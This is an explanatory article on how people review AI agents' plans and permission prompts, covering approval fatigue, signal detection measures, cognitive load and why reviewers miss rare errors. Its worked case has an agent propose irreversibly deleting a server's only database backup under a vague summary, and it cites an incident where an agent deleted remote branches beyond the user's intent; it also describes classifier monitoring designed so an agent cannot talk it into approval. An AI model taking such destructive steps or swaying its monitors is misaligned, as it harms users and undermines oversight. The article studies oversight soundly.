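# How well people review AI-generated plans: cognitive load, overreliance and the effect of AI-written summaries

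## What a person does when approving an AI agent's plan

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. It is built around a large language model (LLM), which on its own can only reply to text with text. The tools let the model's output open files, run commands, search the web or change things on other computers. The agent works in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

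Some of these actions are hard to undo, so most agents ask a person for approval at some stage. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent runs. The reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or changes what an agent proposes. A plan is the ordered list of steps that an agent proposes before it acts.

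### An agent asked to free disk space

An invented case makes the reviewer's job concrete. A small company runs its web shop on one server, and the server's disk is almost full. The administrator types "free up disk space on the shop server" and goes back to other work. A few minutes later the agent has looked through the disk and proposes eight steps:

1. Measure how much space each folder takes up.
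2. Delete compressed log files older than 30 days.
3. Empty the cache of downloaded software packages.
4. Delete temporary files that no program has opened for a week.
5. Uninstall two outdated versions of the operating system's core.
6. Delete the folder `/srv/db-export-old` (140 GB, unchanged since March).
7. Restart the database and the web server.
8. Measure the free space again and report it.

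Above the list stands a one-line summary, also written by the AI: "Remove old files and restart services."

Step six is the problem, because the folder holds the only backup of the shop's customer database. The nightly copy to a second machine broke in March and nobody has repaired it. Nothing in the summary is false, since the folder is old and consists of files. The letters "db" and the word "export" in the plan are a hint for a reader who knows that people often back up a database by exporting it. The trace (the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results) gives clearer evidence, because it includes the names of the database files, which appeared when the agent listed the folder's contents. Nothing in the agent's work mentions the broken nightly copy, but the administrator got an email about it in March.

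### The four points of review

A person can judge an agent's work when the plan is ready, when a single action is about to run, while the work is under way, and when it is finished. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other command-line work, shows something on the screen at each of these points.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it edits nothing until the reviewer approves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the standard answers: "Yes, and use auto mode", "Yes, manually approve edits" and "No, keep planning". The reviewer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. A reviewer who chooses to approve edits manually then reviews the agent's actions one by one. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier that allows or blocks each action, does most of that reviewing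 instead. An administrator who approves an eight-step plan in auto mode may therefore never see step six again. xAI's *Plan Mode* also drafts a plan for approval before any edit. xAI recommends it for unclear or high-impact work and advises users to skip it for obvious fixes. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets the user revise the plan before the agent starts.

A permission prompt is a narrower request to approve one action, such as a command, just before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's sample prompt has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), the line "This command requires approval" and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The reviewer can answer yes, yes and don't ask again about commands of this form, yes and switch to auto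 mode, or no. For step six, the description might be "Remove old export folder" and the command `rm -r /srv/db-export-old`. The reviewer now sees the exact command, which the summary left out, but no longer sees the rest of the plan and still has no list of the folder's contents.

The human reviewer of such a prompt sees the command together with a description written by the agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic removes these descriptions and the agent's other prose before its own classifier judges an action, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.

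The number of approval prompts depends on the task and on the person's earlier answers. Wang and colleagues write that a request such as "refactor the authentication module" (rewrite the part of a program that handles logins) can set off dozens of them. Answering "don't ask again" reduces the number. For a command, this answer saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, so one key press can approve later commands in advance. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. It introduced auto mode to address this. In recent versions of Claude Code, an ordinary session starts in auto mode unless a setting changes the default, so someone who wants to judge single actions usually has to choose Manual mode first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists "irreversibly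 destroying files that existed before the session" among the actions the classifier blocks by default, so the classifier could stop step six. The same document warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

While the agent works, the trace grows on the screen, mostly in shortened form. Three calls to the workplace chat service Slack appear as "Called slack 3 times", and Anthropic's *Interactive mode* gives the key combination that opens the detailed record. Anthropic also offers a quieter view that shows only the user's last request, a one-line summary of the tool calls and the final response. The Esc key stops the agent at any moment. But apart from permission prompts, the reviewer sees no questions, and the work continues unless they intervene, so looking away is in effect approval. There is little time to stop step six, because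 deleting even a large folder can take seconds.

The agent finishes with a closing message. If the work was programming, the reviewer can open a diff, which GitHub defines as a before-and-after comparison, and see which lines the agent added or removed. A disk clean-up leaves less to look at. The closing message reports plenty of free space, the shop is running, and the loss will become apparent only when somebody needs the backup. Rewinding the session would not restore the folder. Claude Code saves snapshots so that users can undo changes, but Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* explains that these cover only the agent's own file edits, and the folder was deleted by a command. An optional feature described in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, off by default, has a side agent reread the conversation and show a note about something the user may have missed, such as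 a tradeoff that the agent chose without pointing it out. The side agent has no tools, so it could warn about the folder based only on what the conversation already contains.

A summary here means a shorter AI-written account of a plan or a trace that the reviewer sees instead of the original or alongside it. The line above the eight steps and the closing message are both summaries. The short description in a permission prompt serves much the same purpose for a single command.

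### The steps of an approval judgement

Approving a plan carefully involves six mental tasks: recalling the goal, understanding each step, predicting its effects, comparing them with what was wanted, looking for what is missing, and deciding. In practice, people skip some tasks, combine others and return to earlier ones. Separating the tasks is still useful for analysis because each makes a different demand on attention or working memory. A person can direct attention at only a few things at a time, and working memory is the small store that holds what they are thinking about at the moment.

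Rereading the request reminds the administrator of only part of her goal. She typed "free up disk space", but she also wants to keep the shop running and lose nothing that the company needs. She has to recall these unwritten aims from long-term memory, often just after switching from another task. Wang and colleagues count this repeated switching between the agent's actions and one's own work as part of the burden of approving.

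Then she has to understand what each step does. For step six, she has to know that `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it, and that a server's command line normally has no recycle bin. She again recalls this from long-term memory, but reading the list also takes steady attention from the first line to the last. Steps two to five are routine housekeeping, and step six looks routine too. It even starts with the same verb as two of them.

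Predicting effects takes more effort because the reviewer has to run the plan forward in her head and keep track of the state in which each step leaves the server. In this plan, step six deletes the backup and step seven restarts the database. A restart occasionally damages a database, which then has to be restored from a backup. Someone who judges the steps one at a time can find the restart harmless and never notice the danger of the combination. Prediction also requires facts from outside the plan. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all the temporary files in a project's folder. Whether this is safe depends on how that user's project is laid out and how the user works, and a list of forbidden commands doesn't contain that information.

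To compare the effects with the goal, the reviewer must hold both in working memory at once. Step six serves the administrator's typed request very well, because it frees 140 GB, and fails only the part of her goal that she left out. Anthropic describes a similar case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

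Unlike the other parts of the review, looking for missing steps gives the reviewer nothing on the screen to start from. She has to work out what a good plan would include and compare the proposal with it. A good plan for this server would include checking that another backup exists before deleting the folder, or copying the folder somewhere else first. The eight proposed steps include neither.

Finally, the administrator decides, weighing the chance and size of a loss against the harm of delay while the disk is still filling up. Approving takes one key press, but a useful rejection requires her to think of a reason and type it. In Claude Code, a bare "No" to a permission prompt normally stops the agent's turn, while a "No" with a comment gives the agent an explanation and lets it continue working. She can also put off the decision for a minute and look inside the folder, which in this case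 would probably tell her enough to decide.

If she reads only the summary, she can still recall the goal and decide whether to approve the plan. But she can do almost none of the thinking between those two steps, because "old files" doesn't identify a specific folder whose loss she could consider.

### Cognitive load, automation bias, complacency and overreliance

Four terms recur in writing about this kind of review, and authors do not always distinguish them. The same bad plan can illustrate all four.

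Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. Suppose the administrator reads the plan while on the phone to a supplier. By step six she is keeping track of the goal, the effects of four deletions or removals, and the conversation. Her cognitive load is high, but she may still catch the problem.

Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. In this version, the March email about the broken backup is open in another window, but she trusts the plan's label, which calls the folder old, and disregards the email. Researchers call this an error of commission. Automation bias can also cause an error of omission, where she misses a problem because the agent didn't flag it. If the agent usually attaches a warning to risky steps and attaches none to step six, she may assume that step is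 safe.

Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable machine less than the task requires. The agent has cleaned this server every month for two years without a mishap, so the reviewer reads two steps of its plan and approves it. She hasn't dismissed any evidence of a problem, because she stopped reading before she reached any. She was also complacent last month, when she read only two steps of a plan that was harmless. The definition depends on how much checking the task requires, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Some researchers also doubt that complacency and automation bias are separate, and treat them as overlapping forms of one misuse of automation.

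Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason. Suppose a new colleague reviews the plan in the administrator's place. He reads all eight steps, opens the folder and recognises a database backup. He then checks the company's handbook, which still describes the nightly copy to the second machine, and approves the plan. Few people would call his checking careless, but he has still overrelied on the agent, just as the administrator did when she ignored her email or stopped at step two. Researchers can therefore measure overreliance by counting wrong approvals, but to find out whether bias, complacency or lack of information caused them, they also need to know what the reviewers looked at and what they could have known.

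## How approval quality and cognitive load are measured

The approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers approve, is the easiest measure of human review to obtain because anyone with an agent's logs can calculate it. On its own, it is almost no evidence of how good the review is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects 9 dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones, while another reviewer rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the random reviewer catches only 0.3 dangerous requests on average and has about a three in four chance of catching none.

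The percentage of correct decisions doesn't show how well someone reviews here, because the base rate (the share of all proposals that are bad) is only 1%. A person who approves everything is right 99% of the time and scores higher than the careful reviewer.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected (of 10) | Harmless requests rejected (of 990) | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
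| Careful | 9 | 21 | 97% | 97.8% |
| Random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 96.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99.0% |

Telling these reviewers apart requires looking at dangerous and harmless requests separately. The catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer rejects, is 90% for the careful reviewer and 3% for the random one. The false rejection rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a reviewer rejects, is 2.1% for the careful reviewer and 3% for the random one.

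A catch rate can mislead as badly as an approval rate if it is reported without the false rejection rate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, not people, judge restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's criteria. They varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking. The catch rate stayed between 99.3% and 100% across the five models, but in the most affected model the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. That model ended up rejecting almost every recommendation, which the catch rate alone would not have shown.

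### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains it with a "decision variable", which for a reviewer would be something like suspicion. Dangerous requests raise more suspicion on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Deleting the shop's only backup looked like routine housekeeping, while a harmless command with unfamiliar options can look alarming. The reviewer rejects a request when suspicion passes some threshold. Results therefore depend on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how far apart the two groups are in the suspicion they raise, and on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

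The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, gives the formula, which in the terms used here reads:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. For the careful reviewer, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(2.1%) is −2.03, so d′ is about 3.3. This means the average dangerous request seems 3.3 standard deviations more suspicious to this person than the average harmless one. For the random reviewer, both rates are 3%, so both z values are −1.88 and d′ is 0.

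If the careful reviewer becomes more cautious with the same d′, catching 99% of dangerous requests means rejecting about 160 harmless ones, and the approval rate falls to 83%. If the same reviewer becomes more permissive and catches only half of the dangerous requests, they reject fewer than one harmless request on average, and the approval rate is 99.5%. The approval rate differs by more than 16 percentage points between these two cases, even though the reviewer's ability to tell good requests from bad ones is the same.

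The right remedy for missed errors depends on whether reviewers' sensitivity or their threshold for reporting has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The decline usually comes from a change in threshold, and remedies based on this finding would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the same distinction for people who oversee AI. Some features of the task, the system or the person may change how well people can detect errors, and others may change how readily they report them.

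The best threshold depends on the base rate, on sensitivity, and on how good or bad each possible outcome is (*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, 2018). In the example, harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so the base rate favors rejecting rarely. But a missed danger may do far more harm than a needless rejection, which is a reason to reject more often. Under the theory, the careful reviewer's threshold is best if a miss is about 29 times as harmful as a false rejection. The ratio is surely higher for a company's only customer database, so this reviewer should reject more often.

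The sign of the threshold measure depends on which answer a study counts as "yes", so comparing studies requires checking this for each one. Chen and colleagues count rejecting as "yes", so a negative value means a tendency to reject. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who take advice from an AI, a negative value means a tendency to accept.

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both groups of requests, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov doubt the equal spread in particular. That assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no decisions alone, so reviewers would have to rate how suspicious each request seems on a scale with several steps.

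Small samples are a bigger problem in practice. A reviewer who catches 9 of 10 dangerous requests may have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the reviewer catches all 10, d′ can't be calculated, because z(100%) is infinite. Hautus prefers a correction that adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (dangerous rejected, dangerous approved, harmless rejected and harmless approved). In his simulations, this correction tended to underestimate d′. But with 10 dangerous and 990 harmless requests, it can badly overestimate it. A reviewer who approves everything gets a d′ of about 1.6, because adding 0.5 shifts a rate based on 10 requests far more than one based on 990. The raw counts are worth asking for whenever a study has few bad proposals.

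### How researchers know which proposals were bad

The example assumed that 10 requests were dangerous. Researchers have to establish which requests are dangerous, and the three main ways of doing so are all imperfect.

Researchers can test reviewers by planting flaws in a proposal, called seeded errors, and seeing whether the reviewers catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a "silent defect", which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it had a defect that made the checks fail. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable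 results (39%).

Because the researchers know the right answer in advance, they can compute a catch rate without waiting for anything to go wrong. They can also make sure that reviewers have the information they need to catch an error. Chen and colleagues always displayed the evidence against a bad recommendation, so missing information could not explain a miss. They also checked whether the model named the criterion that the recommendation broke, which it did in 98% of catches. This check helps avoid counting lucky guesses as skill, and the random reviewer would fail it.

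A catch rate from seeded errors depends heavily on which errors the researcher invents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved the silent defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% could have been very different with other tasks. The setting also makes people more alert. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, far more than most users of a good agent would meet, and people search differently when errors are rare. After participants had seen how their first three solutions fared, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that rise, but some of it probably came from learning to expect defects. Resolving a defect is also a stricter measure than noticing one, since a participant can see that something is wrong and still fail to fix it.

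Expert labels avoid the artificial errors, because specialists read real plans or traces afterwards and mark what was wrong. But specialists may mark different things. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced where errors began in 95 failed agent runs. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of these, and in 37 of the 88 the new annotation placed the start of the error before the labelled step. Much of this difference may arise because the earlier labels marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the new ones marked the earliest deviation that led to it. A language model did the new annotation, so the comparison doesn't establish which labels are correct. But a reviewer who approved the early step and rejected the later one would get a different score under each set of labels.

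Experts can also lack relevant facts. An outside expert who didn't know that the nightly copy was broken could reasonably label step six of the disk clean-up plan harmless.

Judging approvals by later harm settles some of these disputes, since people agree that a lost database is a bad outcome. However, only approved proposals can cause harm. If the administrator rejects step six, no loss occurs and there is nothing to count, so incident records can't supply a catch rate. They also miss bad decisions that happen to do no harm, such as deleting the only backup of a database that never fails.

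Harm also appears late and can be hard to trace to its cause. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the typical error entered about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run. Some problems, such as a missing backup, show up only after the agent has finished, and that can take months.

### Measuring cognitive load

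The most common questionnaire for cognitive load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they then compare these six items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. These choices determine each item's weight in an overall score from 0 to 100. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the ratings.

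The questionnaire is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the work. But it produces one score for the whole task, so ten seconds of hard thought about step six may not show up in the score if the rest of the plan was easy. A low score can also mean either that the plan was easy to review or that the person barely reviewed it.

People also use rating scales differently. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants the NASA-TLX and also asked them after each task how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Participants tended to give a higher thoroughness rating after spending longer on a task than was usual for them. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. But participants who generally gave high ratings had not checked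 more than those who generally gave low ones. If workload ratings behave the same way, comparing one person's scores under two designs is safer than comparing scores between people.

Review time can be measured without a questionnaire, and it was one of the better indicators in this study. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. A permission prompt may also stay open for ten minutes because the reviewer is away rather than reading it.

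Logs of keystrokes and cursor movements have a related problem, because they record almost nothing during careful reading. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The researchers suggest that participants may have used the pauses to read and think. If so, the number of clicks would be a poor measure of review.

Another way to measure cognitive load is to give the reviewer a second task during the review, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If the review takes up most of a person's attention, they respond to the tone more slowly or not at all. This method picks up changes in load from moment to moment, which a questionnaire can't do. But the second task adds load, and a conscientious participant may neglect the review to keep up with it. The result also depends on the choice of task, because a sound may compete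 less with reading than a second piece of text would.

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, so it can show whether a reviewer looked at a particular step of a plan, but not whether they understood it. Inferring effort from general eye movements has worked less well. When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled all participants, those who resolved a defect had made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute than those who missed it. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another made more fixations per minute when they caught the defect than when they missed it. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ reliably between caught and missed defects.

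Even a perfect measure of effort would not measure accuracy, because a reviewer can work hard at the wrong thing, for example by checking the spelling of every command in a plan without opening the folder that one of them deletes. Some participants in the programming study ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced the right evidence but misread it. Knowledge matters too. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and the six beginners 17%, though these groups are small. An expert may immediately spot, without feeling any effort, a problem that a beginner misses after ten tiring minutes. A one-line summary, like the one above the disk clean-up plan, can reduce both the load and the chance of catching the problem, so a lower NASA-TLX score is an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many problems.

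### Confidence calibration

Calibration is the match between a reviewer's confidence and their accuracy. Of the judgements a well-calibrated reviewer makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. If reviewers knew when they were likely to be wrong, an organisation could ask for a second opinion in just those cases.

Someone who approves all 1,000 requests with 99% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, because 99% of the approvals are correct, but catches none of the requests that should have been rejected. Researchers therefore also need to check whether people are less confident in their wrong judgements than in their right ones.

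In the programming study, participants' confidence was barely related to whether they had resolved the defect. They rated their confidence that the final solution met all the requirements, and for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Ratings on a five-point scale aren't probabilities, so they can't show exactly how overconfident people were, but they do show that asking "are you sure?" would have flagged few of the failures. Average confidence was almost unchanged in the second round, after participants had seen their first-round results.

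### Review cost

An organisation that pays reviewers will want to know how much review a particular agent needs, as well as how well people review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure this. For each agent, they look for the cheapest arrangement that lets the agent and its reviewers together reach a target reliability, and they report the share of cases that people must check. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells AI data and services to businesses.

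They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers above a certain confidence went through unchecked, and the rest counted as going to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = share unchecked × accuracy of unchecked answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

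The researchers chose each agent's confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Two of the agents had nearly the same accuracy without review, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 147 of the 375 test cases (39.2%), while Sonnet 5 needed review of 111 (29.6%). Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula implies that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unchecked answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

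No people reviewed anything in this test. The researchers assumed that review would produce the right answer in 90% of the cases sent to it, and they acknowledge how much depends on this assumption. GPT-5.4's arrangement still meets the target if review succeeds at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5's if it succeeds at least 67.7% of the time. Studies still need to measure whether real reviewers reach such rates. The 39% in the programming study is a reason not to take 90% for granted, although it can't directly replace that figure because it comes from different work and counts only defective code.

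The two percentages are also less exact than they look. To be safe, the researchers chose cut-offs that cleared the target by five points on the first half of the cases. Both arrangements then exceeded 80% reliability on the second half, so less review might have been enough. The share of cases needing review also depends on how finely an agent grades its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%, because the nearest cut-off available for Qwen overshot the target by a wide margin. Chatrath and colleagues call the share at a single target a noisy summary and prefer to compare agents over a range of targets. The share also doesn't measure review time, and the cases an agent is unsure about may well take people longest.

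An accuracy target is even less suited to approving an agent's actions, because dangerous requests may be rare. If only 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the agent is already right 99% of the time, so any accuracy target up to 99% requires no review. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), on software that extracts facts from police crash reports, addresses the same problem with rare facts by setting the target for the flagged cases alone. The measure is then the share of flagged cases a person must check for a given percentage of the flags to be correct. That share still depended on which labels were used as the standard. For all nine facts where a comparison was possible, less review was needed when the standard was human judgements than when it was the incomplete coded entries in the crash records. For an agent's permission prompts, the more useful target would be a catch rate, the share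 of bad requests that reviewers catch, but measuring it again requires knowing which requests were bad.

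## Theories of why reviewers miss errors

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to resolve 61% of the silent defects, and there are several possible explanations. Their attention may have faded, or they may have been occupied with other parts of the task. They may have decided that more checking wasn't worth the time. Some may not have known enough to recognise the defect. Each explanation could also account for why an administrator might approve step six, and each has its own body of research, most of it older than AI agents.

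### Fading attention and rare targets

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the results of his Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported its rare double steps. Their detection declined after about half an hour, according to the wiki page *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals only when the task loaded their memory and events came quickly. In other tasks, they mostly became more reluctant to report a signal.

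Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, but a plan stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and cancer screening, where the image remains until the radiologist moves on. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to someone who watches an agent's trace scroll past for an hour. Research on rare targets is a closer match for plans and permission prompts.

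Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and answered "no tool" much faster. In a 2007 repetition with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed 46% of targets when targets were rare. Researchers call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Training doesn't seem to prevent it. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

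A leading explanation is that people shift two thresholds when targets are rare. They need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless plans would then need a stronger hint than the letters "db" to suspect step six, or might stop reading at step four.

The evidence for a change in the first threshold is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's threshold for reporting a target moved by 1.80 standard deviations between medium and low prevalence (95% confidence interval: 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons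 had usable data.

The shift was also larger by about one standard deviation in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. People who review agents' work rarely get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity affects reviewers. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and as examples of a category become rarer, people begin to include borderline cases they would have left out before. A reviewer who hasn't seen a dangerous command for weeks might start to find harmless ones suspicious, although experiments on visual search have not reliably produced this reversal.

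In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people who missed a rare target had often seen it but answered too quickly, and that they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. The chance to correct an answer helps a radiologist who can reopen a scan more than it helps a reviewer at a permission prompt, because the approved command may have deleted a folder before the reviewer notices the mistake. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

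The overall share of bad plans may also understate the problem, because each kind of error is rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs studied how rarity affects detection in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap may be because players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

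All of this research concerns objects that people find by looking. The administrator can see `/srv/db-export-old` and still need to work out that it is the only backup, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in plan review.

### Competition for attention

An alert reviewer may also miss errors because they are busy with something else. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey review experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They argue that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, both come largely from how people distribute their attention.

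In their model, a reliable machine, a heavy workload and a person's tendency to trust machines together draw attention away from the information needed to check the machine. Sometimes the person doesn't look at that information, or looks at it without taking it in. They then miss problems the machine fails to report and accept its wrong recommendations. Each uneventful use strengthens the habit of not checking, while noticing a failure weakens it.

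The main evidence for complacency comes from flight simulations, in which people miss more failures of an automated system when they also have to steer and manage fuel than when supervising the system is their only job. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

If this theory is right, an administrator who reviews the plan while on the phone would miss step six more often than one who reviews it in silence. Someone running three agents at once would do worse than someone running one, even with the same number of plans to approve. A reviewer who has just watched the agent break something would check more carefully for a while.

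Complacency and automation bias differ in their effects, even if one model covers both. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a decision aid that worked correctly, then made it give either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. So a plan that labels a folder "old" may be more dangerous than one that lists the folder without comment, because the label gives the reviewer a conclusion to accept.

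### When skipping the check is reasonable

Both explanations so far treat a missed error as a failure of attention, but a reviewer with plenty of attention may still have good reason not to check. Suppose a plan has a probability p of being bad. A check costs c, and if the plan is bad, the check has a probability d of finding the error. An error that gets through causes a loss L. The expected costs are then:

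cost without checking = p × L

cost with checking = c + p × (1 − d) × L

The second line includes a loss because some errors survive the check. Checking is worthwhile when the second cost is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

check if p × d × L exceeds c

Suppose the chance of an error is 1% (p = 0.01), a check finds 60% of errors (d = 0.6), and the check takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time (c = $2). If an error would cost $200, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $200 = $1.20, which is less than the $2 it costs, so the reviewer should skip it. If an error would cost $2,000, the check is worth $12, so the reviewer should do it. The check breaks even when an error would cost about $333.

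If each missed error costs $200, a reviewer who approves 1,000 plans without checking them lets through 10 errors on average, for a loss of $2,000. A reviewer who checks every plan spends $2,000 of time and still misses 4 errors, which cost another $800, so the total is $800 higher than without checking.

The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting good plans. If a check also leads the reviewer to reject 5% of good plans, and each of these rejections wastes $20, every check costs about $1 more. The break-even loss rises from $333 to about $500.

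A one-line summary such as "remove old files" gives the reader almost nothing to check, so d is low. If d is 0.05 instead of 0.6, two dollars of reading pays for itself only when the possible loss is above $4,000. People who glance at a poor summary and approve the plan may therefore be acting sensibly given what they were shown, and urging them to read the summary more carefully would achieve little.

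A reviewer can apply the rule correctly and still go wrong by misjudging p. If the true error rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that 50 plans in a row will all be good, but a reviewer who sees such a run may conclude that the agent doesn't make mistakes. L is also hard to judge. An administrator who thinks the folder contains old files might estimate the loss as zero, and she would have to do the check she is considering skipping to find out that she was wrong.

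The answer can also change when someone else suffers the loss. Suppose the error would cost $2,000, but the reviewer would bear only 10% of it and the shop's customers the rest. For the reviewer, the check is now worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $200 = $1.20, which is less than the $2 it costs, so skipping it is still the better choice. For the reviewer and customers together, the check is worth $12, so each skipped check wastes a net $10. With these numbers, the reviewer has a financial reason to check only if they bear at least a sixth of the loss. Employees have a similar incentive to skip checks when their company rewards them for finished tasks and rarely traces a loss back to the person who approved it. Conversely, a reviewer who is blamed for every accident but loses nothing from delays will check and reject too much.

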